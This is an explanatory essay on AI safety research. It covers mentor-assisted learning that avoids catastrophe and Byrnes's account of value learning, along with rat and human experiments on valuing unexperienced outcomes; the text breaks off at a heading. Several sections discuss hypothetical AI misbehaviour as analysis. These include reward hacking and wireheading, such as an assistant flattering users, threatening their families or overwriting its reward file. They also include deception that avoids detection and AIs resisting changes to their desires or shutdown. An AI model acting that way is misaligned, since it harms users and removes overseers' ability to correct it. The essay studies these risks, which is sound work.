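Outside a board game or a simple simulation, an agent hardly ever meets exactly the same situation twice. To make any use of earlier advice, it needs to know how far the advice carries over. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assume what they call local generalization:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

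Here x is the present situation, x′ is an earlier one, and m(x) is the action the mentor would take in x. The function μ(x, y) is the chance that taking action y in situation x avoids catastrophe on this step. The distance between the two situations is ‖x − x′‖, and L is a fixed number. So the closer the situations are, the less it can matter if the agent applies the mentor's advice for one to the other.

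Suppose a guide shows someone that it is safe to cross a lake when the ice is 20 centimetres thick. Crossing at 19 centimetres is probably still safe. If crossing is safe at 6 centimetres and certain death at 4, while walking round is always safe, L must be at least 0.5 per centimetre. A larger L gives a weaker guarantee. If the agent's description of the lake leaves out the thickness of the ice, two lakes that need different actions can have a distance of zero. No value of L works in that case, because the agent again faces two worlds it cannot tell apart.

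In this model the agent never observes μ, since nobody observes the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen. It therefore has no ground-truth check on how dangerous anything is, and learns only what the mentor does. Its goal is to have nearly the same chance as the mentor of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps, while asking for help on a shrinking fraction of steps.

Even with local generalization, this is impossible in general. Picture a line divided into 10,000 sections, with a million situations spread evenly along it. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe. The other carries a small risk of catastrophe, which peaks at 1 in 20,000 in the middle of the section and averages 1 in 40,000. The safe action can differ from section to section, and the agent can't infer it from advice about other sections. If the agent asks its mentor for help 1,000 times, it learns about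 at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the other 9,000. Each wrong guess adds only a tiny risk, but the agent will make about 450,000 of them, which reduces its chance of avoiding catastrophe to about 1 in 77,000. The mentor avoids it with certainty.

The solution is to assume that the mentor follows a rule simple enough to learn from examples, in the same technical sense that makes learning possible when there are no catastrophes. The agent keeps a set of candidate rules. At random intervals it asks the mentor what to do, then lowers the weight of every rule that doesn't match the answer. These random questions keep the number of mistakes down. The rest of the time, the agent picks a rule according to the weights. Before acting on that rule, it looks for a similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose the same action, and asks for help if it finds none close enough. This check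 limits the harm from each mistake.

If situations differ in only one respect, such as the thickness of the ice, and L = 1, then over a million steps the agent asks for help about 100,000 times and makes about 100 mistakes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each mistake adds at most a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, so the extra risk over the whole run is at most about 1 per cent. This limit shrinks towards zero as T grows.

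The number of requests can grow as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The exponent is below 1, so the rate of requests falls toward zero, but extremely slowly when n is large. The table again ignores constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions | Requests grow as | Requests in a million steps | Steps until the agent asks 10 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
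| 1 | T^0.83 | 100,000 | 10^6 |
| 2 | T^0.90 | 250,000 | 10^10 |
| 10 | T^0.98 | 720,000 | 10^42 |

These are upper limits, and an agent may need fewer requests in an easier environment. But ten dimensions are few for describing a hospital ward or a busy street, and 10^42 steps are more than any agent will ever take. The theorem shows that an agent can in principle become self-sufficient, but it doesn't guarantee that this will happen within a useful time.

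An agent could avoid catastrophe and still achieve nothing. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend the guarantee to reward, in environments with traps, no resets and infinitely many possible states. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place but acts independently. An agent that falls into a trap therefore keeps falling further behind a mentor who avoided it, even if the agent does as well as it can from there. They prove that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in the earlier sense also earns, without modification, nearly as much reward as the mentor. As far as they know, nobody had proved this before for an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment.

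Unlike Kosoy's agent, theirs doesn't need a finite list of hypotheses, but it is only guaranteed to do about as well as the mentor. If the mentor leads it into disaster, the guarantee still holds but is worthless. Plaut and colleagues accept this in the 2024 paper, and suggest that it may be better not to attempt a high-stakes application if nobody can be trusted to avoid catastrophe in it.

In his 2026 research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut calls it unrealistic to require the agent to measure similarity perfectly. When he and his colleagues moved the goal in a video game, several established methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking for help at random.

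### When help comes too late

In the theorems, the agent can wait for an answer before it acts. But a car that meets an unfamiliar obstacle at 100 kilometres an hour may have only a second to respond. Plaut proposes that the agent act cautiously until help arrives, either by doing nothing or by following a fallback policy. This works if a safe fallback exists. Stopping halfway through an operation does not make the patient safe, so the designers of a surgical robot would need to give it a better fallback that they already knew was safe.

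There may also be too few people to ask for help. Plaut argues that developers should not release agents for high-stakes work unless someone can at least partly supervise them, but he expects commercial pressure to lead some developers to release them anyway. He also concedes that an agent whose aims conflict with its mentor's would probably avoid asking.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut and Liaw, 2025) studies when an agent with nobody to ask should abstain. The agent has already learned a policy that works well in familiar situations. At each step it either follows that policy or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0 and doesn't reveal what the policy would have earned. The origin represents a fully familiar situation, where the policy's reward is known to be positive. Farther from the origin, the reward can become arbitrarily negative, but it changes by at most L per unit of distance.

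Suppose the policy earns 1 at the origin and L is 2. At a distance of 0.2 it must earn at least 0.6, so following it is safe. At a distance of 3 it might earn as little as −5, and at 100 as little as −199. The agent divides the nearby situations into small regions and follows its policy in each until it has enough evidence that the policy does badly there. Beyond a certain radius it always abstains, even though the policy might have worked well there. The radius grows with the number of steps the agent expects to run.

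If situations arrive independently from one fixed distribution, the agent's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps. As with the requests for help, the bound weakens quickly as the number of dimensions grows. The model lets the agent carry on after any loss, so it covers mistakes that cause very large losses but not the agent's death. The agent also has to begin near the origin, where the worst possible loss is small. If every situation it meets is far from anything familiar, it has nowhere safe to start exploring, and no algorithm can keep its regret from growing in proportion to the number of steps.

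## The view that some values are better left uncorrected

Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, so experience has never tested the value he gives to smoking. If he took it up, nicotine would probably produce reward and raise that value. The higher value would be more accurate in that it would better predict the reward from his next cigarette, but he would be worse off for having it. He would therefore rather leave the value unchecked, whereas learning theorists look for other ways to check values that experience doesn't test.

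### What a fully corrected agent wants

Correction brings the value function closer to the reward function, so it helps only if the reward function rewards the right things. Suppose a company trains an AI assistant on its users' approval, scored out of 10. The numbers are invented, but the last row is based on an example in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, where an AI kidnaps people's families to force them to give good feedback.

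| What the assistant does | Approval | Worth to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Gives honest advice | 7 | 7 |
| Flatters the user | 8 | 2 |
| Threatens the user's family | 10 | −1,000 |

An assistant that has tried only honest advice values it at 7 and the other two actions at their starting value of zero, so it keeps giving honest advice. An assistant that has learned the correct reward for all three will make threats. Every update made its values predict reward more accurately.

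Researchers call this specification gaming, meaning that the agent earns high reward by exploiting a flaw in how its designers defined success. Byrnes doubts that designers can remove every such flaw. He invites readers to write down a reward function that would make an AI support human well-being, and promises to explain how an AI could game it. He also expects the learning algorithm to keep pushing the agent towards whatever flaws remain.

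The extreme case is wireheading, in which the agent takes control of the reward signal. If users' approval reaches an assistant as a number in a file, the assistant can write 10 there and ignore the users. An agent whose values matched its reward perfectly in every situation, including this one, would prefer tampering with the file to any honest work that scored less than 10.

An agent may learn for a long time without coming to want only reward. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, which makes an agent want more reward, other things being equal, from a strong one, which makes it want nothing else. He thinks almost everyone has at most the weak drive. If a child has learned that sweets bring pleasure and later learns that certain signals in her brain predict the same pleasure, those signals gain no value, because the sweets already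 predict it correctly. The signals also come slightly too late, since credit goes mainly to whatever was active just before the reward.

### Judging plans by present values

Even an agent that knows how to seize its reward signal may not want to. Abram Demski, who studies the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, contrasts agents that predict their future reward with observation-utility agents, which apply their present utility function to what they expect to observe. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome. The two kinds of agent choose the plan p that maximises, respectively:

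E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T | p]

E[U_now(o₁, o₂, …, o_T) | p]

Here E is the expected value, each r is a reward the agent will receive, each o is an observation it will make, and U_now is the utility function it has when it chooses.

Suppose a robot looks after a garden for 100 days. A scoring unit checks the pictures from the robot's camera and gives the robot a reward of 6 for each day that the garden looks healthy. The robot could rewire the unit to give 10 a day whatever the pictures show, and then let the plants die. A reward predictor would rewire the unit because that brings a total reward of 1,000 instead of 600. An observation-utility agent would keep gardening, because it predicts that rewiring would lead to 100 days of pictures of dead plants, which its current utility function values at zero.

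The second robot might still cheat by holding a photograph of a healthy garden in front of its camera. To rule this out, its utility function has to be about gardens instead of pictures. Byrnes's model allows for this because values attach to concepts in the world model. In his example, someone who loves the moon hears that a villain plans to blow it up. She won't try to make herself believe that "the moon" is a paper circle taped to her ceiling, because she judges this self-deception by her present values, and the real moon would still be gone.

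In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) study agents that can rewrite their own utility function or their policy, the rule they use to choose actions. If an agent evaluates future outcomes with the utility function it will have at that time, it has a reason to give itself one that is easy to satisfy. If it uses its present function but ignores how a rewrite would change its later behaviour, it may damage itself by accident. Self-modification is harmless if the agent uses its present function and also anticipates the effects of the rewrite.

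Byrnes pictures a brain-like agent as having desires and a little demon that edits them. If the agent gives something 10 points of desire and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon lowers the desire. Between edits, the agent plans by its current desires, which is why Byrnes can predict that cocaine would feel intense and still not want any. In a discussion with Demski, he argued that such an agent therefore resembles an observation-utility agent with a messy utility function that something outside keeps changing. Demski found this reasonable but thought it would be hard to give the agent feedback that ruled out the wrong interpretation that the reward signal is what matters.

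### Stopping one kind of learning

In a brain-like agent, separate learning algorithms continuously update the world model and the value function. An AI that stopped learning about the world would soon be useless, but Byrnes thinks its designers might be able to limit updates to its desires.

Designers could stop all updates to an AI's values after a fixed time. Programmers often do something similar, called early stopping, when they train a model, because the model tends to learn simple, general patterns first and fit random noise later. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has suggested that an AI might likewise learn the desire its designers intended before it learns how to exploit their mistakes.

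Byrnes is sceptical, because the intended desire may not be the simpler one. Suppose an AI makes 100 misleading statements, and its users notice 20 of them and give it a reward of −5 each time. The concept "being misleading" predicts the average reward of −1, which is wrong for every statement, while "getting caught being misleading" predicts all 100 rewards exactly. Byrnes expects the AI to learn the second concept first, because it connects directly to the user's visible annoyance. If so, early stopping would leave the AI with the wrong desire, no matter how early it happened.

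He therefore looks for ways to block some updates and allow others. For example, designers could insert a desire and protect it, an agent could protect its own desires, or innate circuitry could update a reaction only in certain circumstances.

### The 2023 plan

In 2023, Byrnes proposed choosing a desire for an AI and putting it in by hand. He asked readers to imagine that the person they admire most tells them, at an impressionable age, that the moon is awesome. The idea of the moon would gain a strongly positive value in their minds, making moon posters and trips to the moon attractive too.

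Programmers might be able to do the same thing directly. They would first let a brain-like AI learn about the world until it had a concept of human flourishing. Then they would find the activity in the AI that represents this concept, perhaps by recording what is active when someone in a video says "human flourishing", and give it a very high value. Finally, they would limit later updates so that this desire could never fade and no other desire could become as strong.

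Byrnes listed many things that could go wrong. The recorded activity might represent a person saying "human flourishing" in a video. If everything else had a value of zero, the AI might not recharge its batteries unless it kept in mind how this would help people flourish. It could learn to value useful habits for their own sake, but might later decide it preferred them to human flourishing. The programmers would also have to make their change after the AI understood the concept but before it was able and willing to stop them. Byrnes called the plan the least bad he knew of, and said he could not tell whether it would lead to a good future.

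By 2025 he had become more pessimistic, largely because a concept can change even when its value is fixed. He describes "human flourishing" as a fuzzy bundle of associations that changes as the AI learns. Suppose the bundle consists of health, pleasure and freedom, which have usually gone together in the AI's experience, and the programmers have fixed its value at +10. Then somebody invents a way to keep people healthy and blissful in a permanent sleep. If the three associations count equally, the concept is two-thirds active and the sleep scores about 6.7. If the AI has come to treat freedom as essential, the concept may be barely active and the sleep scores close to zero. The programmers fixed the value at +10 in both cases but never decided which association should matter more.

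Byrnes gives the example of helping an unhappy religious fundamentalist to lose his faith, which fits some associations of "helpful" and conflicts with others. An AI without a person's innate social reactions might form a preference almost at random in such a case, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace its confused concept of "helpful" with new concepts that start at a value of zero, and so become indifferent.

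Byrnes later doubted his explanation of why "human flourishing" seems so easy to apply, but the problem with fuzzy concepts would remain either way. Some researchers hope to find a concept precise enough to stay clear however the world changes. Byrnes doesn't consider this hopeless, but he knows of no such concept that would be safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly and would also help protect society from other, dangerous AIs. Some people expect a failure to cause human extinction, while others expect philosophical mistakes or a future that is good but less good than it could have been. Byrnes leans towards the more drastic outcomes, but calls this "a vibe, without much of a crisp argument underneath it".

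### Agents that protect their desires

Byrnes calls his avoidance of cigarettes deliberate incomplete exploration. An agent does this when it avoids an experience because the reward would change its values in a way it doesn't want, which requires understanding itself well enough to predict the change. Mark Twain's cat avoids cold stoves because it expects them to hurt, but someone who has never smoked may avoid cigarettes even though she expects to enjoy them.

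An AI might also have more direct methods, such as lowering its own learning rate, building a successor that learns differently, or giving itself a way to inspect each update and cancel it before it takes effect. Byrnes notes that people have nothing comparable, because brain surgery is much harder than editing code.

He gives the example of a man who desperately wants to prevent nuclear war and is leading a disarmament project that will take years. Someone offers the man a drug that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. Suppose the project has a 30 per cent chance of success if he stays motivated and 5 per cent if he doesn't, and he values success at 100. By his present values, taking the drug would reduce the project's expected value by 30 − 5 = 25. He will refuse it unless he now values his own bliss at more than 25, however happy the drug would make him.

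An agent that wants something in the distant future will usually do better if it keeps wanting it. This is an instance of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will find some of the same steps useful. Byrnes therefore expects advanced AIs to resist changes to their desires by default, though he doesn't think this is inevitable. People often welcome the ways their values change with age, although one could object that they are judging the change by the values it gave them. Byrnes wouldn't mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if he stopped loving his children. An AI might come to want its designers to keep correcting it, which is part of what researchers call corrigibility.

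The desires that an AI protects may be bad. If the assistant acquires a taste for flattery early and learns to avoid users who object, it will never get the feedback that would have changed this. Byrnes points out that the result may depend on which desires the agent happens to acquire first, and perhaps even on the random numbers used to start its training. Designers can study a reward function and ask what an agent that maximised it would do, but an agent that stopped learning partway is harder to predict.

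Limiting updates can also undermine other safety measures. *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* proposes a way to redefine an AI's goal so that the AI does useful work and still lets people shut it down. A comment on *Reward Function Design* points out that this approach needs the AI to optimise for the reward. If the AI's desires stop changing before they match the new reward, it may have no reason to accept a shutdown.

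### Compassion and phobias

Byrnes's third example involves rewards that depend on what an agent is thinking as well as what it does. He imagines a supernatural being, Omega, that offers him a series of secret bargains. On the first day, he can prevent 100,000 people from contracting HIV by putting a speck of dust in the eye of a distant alien, and he accepts. By the tenth day, he can get his spouse a small bubble tea by destroying a planet of billions of peaceful aliens, and he refuses.

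Byrnes compares himself with an AI in a laboratory that breaks a small rule without being noticed and gets its reward. The AI learns that breaking rules unnoticed is a good idea, and moves on to more serious offences. Nobody will catch Byrnes either, so on a simple account of reinforcement learning he should become more callous with each bargain. He thinks this doesn't happen because the learned detector behind his displeasure at the aliens' suffering updates only while people are physically present. At other times its learning rate is zero, though it still responds to his thoughts. He can therefore spend years away from a friend without learning that the friend's suffering doesn't matter, whereas a simple discounted learner would lose its fear of a quiet volcano in that time.

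The detector is still a hypothesis. One reader thought that fear of punishment and dependence on other people explain more of human decency than Byrnes allows. Byrnes replied that he was using human kindness to show that such a motive is possible, not to claim anything about how common it is.

The same arrangement can preserve a mistake. If the thought of a spider causes strong arousal, and innate circuitry stays in defer-to-predictor mode, then encountering thousands of harmless garden spiders may not change the reaction. Byrnes identifies this with what the psychiatrist Scott Alexander calls a trapped prior, an expectation so strong that contrary experience no longer weakens it. Alexander's own explanation is that the expectation distorts the experience, so someone terrified of dogs may have a horrible time with a friendly one.

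A fear can fade even if it distorts the experiences that would correct it. Suppose a man values meeting dogs at −10, meeting a friendly dog is actually worth +2, and his experience is 90 per cent expectation and 10 per cent the actual value. The meeting then feels like 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 2 = −8.8. This is slightly better than he expected, so his value rises, and after enough meetings it will approach +2. But if he also panics, and the panic makes the meeting worse by 3, it feels like −11.8 and he leaves more afraid than he arrived. A fear stays trapped only if it shuts out the evidence completely or adds enough distress of its own. Gradual exposure can help because it can start with something that may not cause panic, such as a picture of a dog.

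### By design or by accident

Compassion for absent people and fear of garden spiders both last because something stops reward from updating them. To defend one and not the other, we need to ask why the updates stop. A value is unchecked by design if someone has a reason, independent of the value itself, to expect that reward would make it worse. A non-smoker has such a reason to leave her aversion to smoking untested, because she can see what happens to smokers. Nobody decided to protect the fear of spiders in this way, or to have people judge how bad extinction is without experiencing it. Those two values are unchecked by accident, and the lack of correction is not evidence that they are right or wrong.

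An agent will find it hard to make this distinction by examining its own values. Suppose one robot wants healthy plants, while another has learned to want plastic ones because they look healthy all year. Each predicts that more training will change what it wants and concludes, by its present values, that this would be bad. Their reasoning is equally sound. A reader of Byrnes's 2023 plan described people who say they value peace and harmony but actually avoid conflict, which makes lasting peace harder to achieve. If someone points this out, they will judge the criticism by the value they already have, and dealing with the conflict will seem like a threat to harmony.

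The smoker's case is also less clear than it looks. The same reader tried opioids and felt enough of a pull to fear taking them again, but found much later that they had lost their appeal. The reader thinks the danger is getting stuck between learning that a drug feels good and learning that it isn't worth it. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that a little correction can be worse than either none or a lot. Someone deciding whether to try a first cigarette can't know whether she would get past the dangerous stage.

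Designers have more ways to investigate. They know which updates their code prevents, and if an AI avoids some situation, they can put a copy of it there and see how the copy's desires change. They have to read those desires directly, because a copy that behaves well may only be trying not to get caught, and Byrnes expects the desires to become a complicated mess. Designers must also judge for themselves whether the new desires are better than the old ones, because the reward function can't be used to test whether it is right.

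They can run the copy through an irreversible catastrophe only in simulation, where it receives whatever reward they chose for that outcome. If the copy's value for the catastrophe changes, they learn that the AI's original value differed from their reward, but not which of the two was wrong.

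## Evidence on whether value reaches outcomes never experienced

Psychologists can test part of this dispute by changing a rat's body so that something it has always disliked would now benefit it. If values come only from an animal's own past rewards, the rat should avoid the thing until it has tried it again, but if knowing what the thing is can supply a value, the rat should want it straight away. Experiments have found both results.

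### Rats that wanted salt at once

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats in a chamber with three levers. After one lever came out of the wall with a sound, a tube squirted water three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever signalled sugar water, and a third signalled nothing. The rats gaped in disgust at the salt water and soon learned to turn away from its lever, but they approached the sugar lever and nibbled it.

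After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of severe salt shortage, a state these rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without salt or sugar. When the salt lever first appeared, the rats went straight to it, sniffed it and gnawed it. They pressed it over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day, and more than 80 per cent of them also made the tongue and paw movements that rats make when they taste something pleasant. Their behaviour towards the other two levers hardly changed, so general excitement can't explain the result. Days later, when their salt levels were back to normal, the rats lost interest in the salt lever, although they had not tasted the strong solution again.

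A simple TD learner could not do this. Its stored value for the lever would be negative, and without a new reward there would be no error to change it. Robinson and Berridge instead use a formula that combines the stored value with the animal's present state:

Ṽ(s) = r + log κ + γV(s′)

Here r is what the rat has learned about the cue, κ (kappa) represents the rat's bodily state, and the last term is the same as in the TD rule. During training κ is 1, so log κ is zero and the cue keeps its learned value. Suppose that value is −3 and salt shortage raises log κ to 5. If we ignore the last term, the cue is now worth +2. But the formula doesn't explain why only the salt lever's value changed. That requires κ to rise only for cues that predict salt, so the brain must have kept a record of which taste each lever predicts.

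In *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, Byrnes proposes that the rat has learned to predict an imminent salty taste when it sees the lever. This prediction is the same whether or not the rat needs salt, but innate circuitry responds to it with positive valence only when the rat is short of salt. Salt deficiency can be fatal, so he isn't surprised that the genome supplies this rule instead of leaving it to trial and error.

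If he is right, the experiment refutes the idea that every value comes from the individual's own rewards, but it doesn't show that knowledge alone can supply one. The rat's world model predicted salt, but the judgement that salt was now good came from its genome. The genome had some basis for that judgement because wild rats run short of salt, but it has no basis for judging a reactor meltdown.

There are other possible explanations. Robinson and Berridge note that training with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to treat a metal lever as attractive. Byrnes wonders whether the rats had sometimes been slightly short of salt while eating slightly salty feed. If so, their value functions might have generalised from that experience, and the strong salt would be less novel than it seems. He thinks this is less likely than his own account, but worth checking.

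### Rats that had to taste first

Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues at Cambridge found a different pattern. He and Dawson trained hungry rats to earn sugar water with one action and food pellets with another. They then made the rats thirsty and recorded how often they performed each action when neither produced a reward. Sugar water relieves thirst and dry pellets don't, so a rat that could work this out should have favoured the action that used to bring sugar water. The rats did so only if they had previously consumed both rewards while thirsty. Researchers call this incentive learning, because the animal has to learn what a reward is worth in a bodily state by consuming it in that state.

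Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, tested how 32 rats responded to a change from thirst to satiety. The rats first tasted a new drink in a separate cage, half while thirsty and half while sated. They then all learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for the drink. Finally, the researchers gave half of each group free access to water and tested every rat with a lever that no longer delivered anything.

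| State when first tasting the drink | State in the test | Presses as a share of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Sated | Sated | 40% |
| Thirsty | Sated | 107% |
| Sated | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |

The rats that had never tasted the drink while sated kept pressing the lever for it as much as before, although they had just drunk their fill. When the lever began to deliver the drink again, both sated groups pressed less than the thirsty ones, relative to their training. So the drink was worth less to the sated rats, but the inexperienced ones had not anticipated its lower value.

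Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, tested the opposite change with 28 rats. The rats learned to press while sated, and thirst made them press more only if they had tasted the drink while thirsty.

These results count against the view that knowledge supplies missing values, at least for rats. The animals had learned that the lever brought the drink, and they could presumably feel whether they were thirsty, but they did not combine the two. Still, they needed only limited experience. The rats tasted the drink in another cage before they had ever seen the lever, and none had pressed the lever in the new state before the test. In a further experiment by Lopez and colleagues, 36 rats learned to press a lever for one drink and pull a chain for another. When sated, they cut back on whichever action earned the drink they had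 already tasted while sated. One check on an outcome's value was therefore enough to change the value of a particular action that led to it.

Rats that learned to work for a reward while thirsty have sometimes adjusted their behaviour when experimenters made them hungry, without first tasting the reward while hungry. Shipley and Colwill found in 1996 that thirsty rats adjusted at once when the sugar water was more dilute. Dickinson and Balleine obtained the same result and suggested that weak sugar water tastes much like plain water, which the rats had drunk when thirsty all their lives. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* reports that the effect of re-tasting food depended on how much training the rats had had. Byrnes explains such findings by proposing that value gradually moves from the reward to the action, so a well-practised rat may act without thinking about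 what it will get.

### How both results can hold

In the salt experiment, the lever stayed out for eight seconds, and during training the salt arrived when the lever withdrew. In the Cambridge experiments, the rat had to press the lever, walk to a food or drink tray, push open a flap and start to eat or drink. Byrnes thinks these extra seconds and steps may account for the difference.

In his model, a change of bodily state can alter an animal's behaviour by two routes. The first is the learned valence prediction, which can cover distant outcomes but has to learn from experience how thirst changes the value of sugar water. The second is what he calls visceral predictions, which concern specific bodily events such as salivation or nausea. Innate circuitry evaluates these predictions according to the body's present needs, so this route needs no experience of the new state. But visceral predictions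 fade quickly when an outcome is a few steps away, at least in rats. A thirsty rat that thinks of pressing the lever therefore has all the information it needs in its brain, but the prediction that sugar water is coming doesn't reach the part of the brain that represents water as good for thirst.

Dickinson and his colleagues found evidence by accident that an action's distance from the reward matters. Balleine (1992) trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and tested them when they were full. Rats that had not tasted the food while full pressed the lever often, as the theory of incentive learning predicts, but rarely opened the flap to the food tray. Their fullness therefore affected only the action closest to the food. The smell of food at the flap may explain this result, but a later series of experiments varied the distance deliberately and found that prior tasting mattered more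 for actions further from the reward.

Dickinson also noticed the effect in himself. On holiday in Sicily, he ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick in the evening. The next morning he got thirsty and went to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he saw the fruit on the stalls, and when he put some in his mouth he gagged.

Robinson and Berridge's own explanation emphasises the cue. A lever that directly signals salt can itself become attractive, while deciding whether to act relies on remembered values. This explanation is hard to separate from Byrnes's because the cue in their experiment was also very close to the taste. Byrnes admits that salt and sugar water might differ for other reasons too, and that either of his two routes could in principle explain the salt result.

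In an experiment that Dickinson and Nicholas published in 1983, rats in a cage could reach salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. A lever opened the salt-water door for some rats and the plain-water door for others, and the other door opened by itself from time to time. When the researchers made the rats short of salt and sealed the doors, both groups pressed the lever more, and by the same amount. Since this included rats whose lever had only ever brought plain water, the extra pressing doesn't show that the rats reasoned that the lever would get them salt. Byrnes suggests that the cage itself made them expect salt, which made whatever they thought of doing seem like a good idea.

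Most outcomes that people never experience are much further off than a drink behind a flap. If innate circuitry can judge only what seems about to happen, it will react to a lorry about to hit a cyclist but not to a plan that would raise her risk of death in thirty years. Byrnes expects the limit to be looser in people. In January 2026 he added that his watermelon example was too simple, because after gagging, Dickinson would presumably have felt his stomach churn at just the idea of watermelon. The rat experiments cannot show how far ahead human visceral predictions reach.

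### Fears learned from other people

People can acquire a fear without being hurt or seeing anyone else hurt. In *Activation of the left amygdala to a cognitive representation of fear* (2001), Elizabeth Phelps and her colleagues told participants that they might get an electric shock while one stimulus was showing and would get none during another. Only this instruction connected the stimulus with a shock. Brain scans showed that the threatening stimulus activated the left amygdala, a region involved in fear. Activation was greater in people with a stronger skin conductance response, which is a measure of sweating.

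People also learn fears by watching. *Social cognition* describes an experiment by Phelps and her colleagues in which participants saw another person receive a painful shock every time a blue square appeared, and came to fear the square themselves. Olsson and Phelps (2004) compared fears learned by watching, from verbal instructions, and from receiving shocks. They sometimes flashed the threatening image and immediately covered it with another, so that participants did not consciously see it. According to the review *Social modulation of decision-making*, participants who had received shocks or watched someone else's distress reacted even to these hidden images, while those who had only been told of the danger reacted only to images they could see.

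So fear learned from instructions seems to depend on recognising the stimulus and recalling what it means, while fear learned by watching others is more like fear learned from pain. But learning by watching also depends on knowing what predicts the pain. In *Observational learning of fear in real time procedure*, one member of each of 35 pairs of male friends watched the other receive shocks. All the observers responded strongly to their friend's reactions, but afterwards only those who had worked out which stimulus came before the shock showed a stronger skin response to that stimulus than to the safe one.

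In these experiments, a sentence from an experimenter was enough to produce a bodily reaction. This goes against a strong reading of Byrnes's cocaine example, in which hearsay barely affects how people feel. But every participant already knew what pain was like, so the sentence connected a new stimulus to a familiar kind of outcome. Both the association view and the knowledge view predict a reaction in that case. No experiment has shown that instruction or observation can give people an accurate value for a kind of harm unlike anything they have felt, and it is hard to see how an experimenter could measure that accuracy.

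Observers can also pick up others' mistakes. *Social learning in humans and other animals* lists sheep, rats, mice, cats and monkeys among the species that learn fear by watching. Mineka and Cook showed some monkeys another monkey that stayed calm near a snake. *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations* recounts that these monkeys later acquired little or no fear when they watched a frightened monkey with a snake. A group that has been lucky with snakes could pass on its calm in this way to young animals that have never met one.

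### Described and experienced risks

Instructions can tell people how likely a harm is as well as what it is. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004) compared being told the probabilities with learning from direct experience. They asked 100 students to choose between pairs of gambles for small amounts of money. Half the students read a description of the possible results and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled options on a screen and could try each one as often as they liked, without winning or losing money, before making a single choice that counted.

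Rare outcomes had more influence on students who read a description of the options than on those who learned by trying them. In one problem, the students could lose 3 for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average, at −3.2. Of those who read the description, 64 per cent accepted the certain loss, compared with 28 per cent of those who learned by trying. In another problem, they could win 3 for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of winning 32. Of the readers, 48 per cent gambled, compared with 20 per cent of the others.

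Much of the difference came from small samples. Students who learned by trying typically made about 15 draws. A student who drew seven times from the gamble had a 48 per cent chance (0.9⁷) of never seeing the large loss. Students who never saw it would have had no reason to fear it, like most of the walkers on the railway line, who never have an accident.

Later researchers disputed whether sampling error alone explained the gap. Fox and Hadar (2006) argued that it did, but Ungemach, Chater and Stewart (2009) still found a gap when each participant's sample matched the true probabilities exactly. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. They found that small samples were the largest cause, because people who could stop sampling whenever they liked often stopped before they had seen every possible outcome. A smaller gap remained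 when there was almost no sampling error, and its size depended on the kind of choice. They also found some signs that people weight described and experienced probabilities differently when one option is safe.

This is the best evidence in people that knowledge can stand in for experience. Reading the probability of a large loss influenced the choices of people who had never drawn it, and in the first problem it led more of them to the better choice. But descriptions don't always make people accurate. In many experiments with described gambles, people give small probabilities too much weight, and nearly half the students chose the gamble described as having a 10 per cent chance of winning. The description also told the students only how likely a loss of 32 was, since they already knew from long experience of spending money how bad it would be.

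### When children understand death

Death is a harder case because nobody has a familiar version of it to draw on. It also helps test the competing views because researchers can study children before and after they understand death.

Nagy (1948) asked 378 Hungarian children about death and concluded that they did not see it as final and inevitable for everyone until about the age of nine. Later researchers put the age lower. Speece and Brent (1984) reviewed the research in *Children's Understanding of Death* and found that most children in modern industrial societies come to understand between the ages of five and seven that the dead cannot come back to life, that their bodies no longer function, and that every living thing dies.

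Children understand part of the concept of death earlier. Barrett and Behne (2005) asked young children in Berlin and in Shuar villages in the Ecuadorian Amazon what sleeping and dead animals could do. By the age of four, children in both places understood that a dead animal, unlike a sleeping one, can no longer act. Shuar children see far more animals killed than children in Berlin do, so the similar age suggests that this understanding needs little experience.

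If people dread death because it ends their empowerment, the fear should appear as soon as a child understands what death is. Slaughter and Griffiths (2007), in *Death Understanding and Fear of Death in Young Children*, interviewed 90 children aged between four and eight and found that those with a more mature understanding of death were less afraid of it, after controlling for age and general anxiety. A young child may imagine death as being alone in the dark, which would activate several innate fears at once, whereas the biological facts may activate fewer. If so, children's fear at that age depends more on what they associate with death than on a calculation of what they would lose. However, the study measured the children at only one point in time, and calmer families may explain death better.

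### Whether the genome can encode a fear of death

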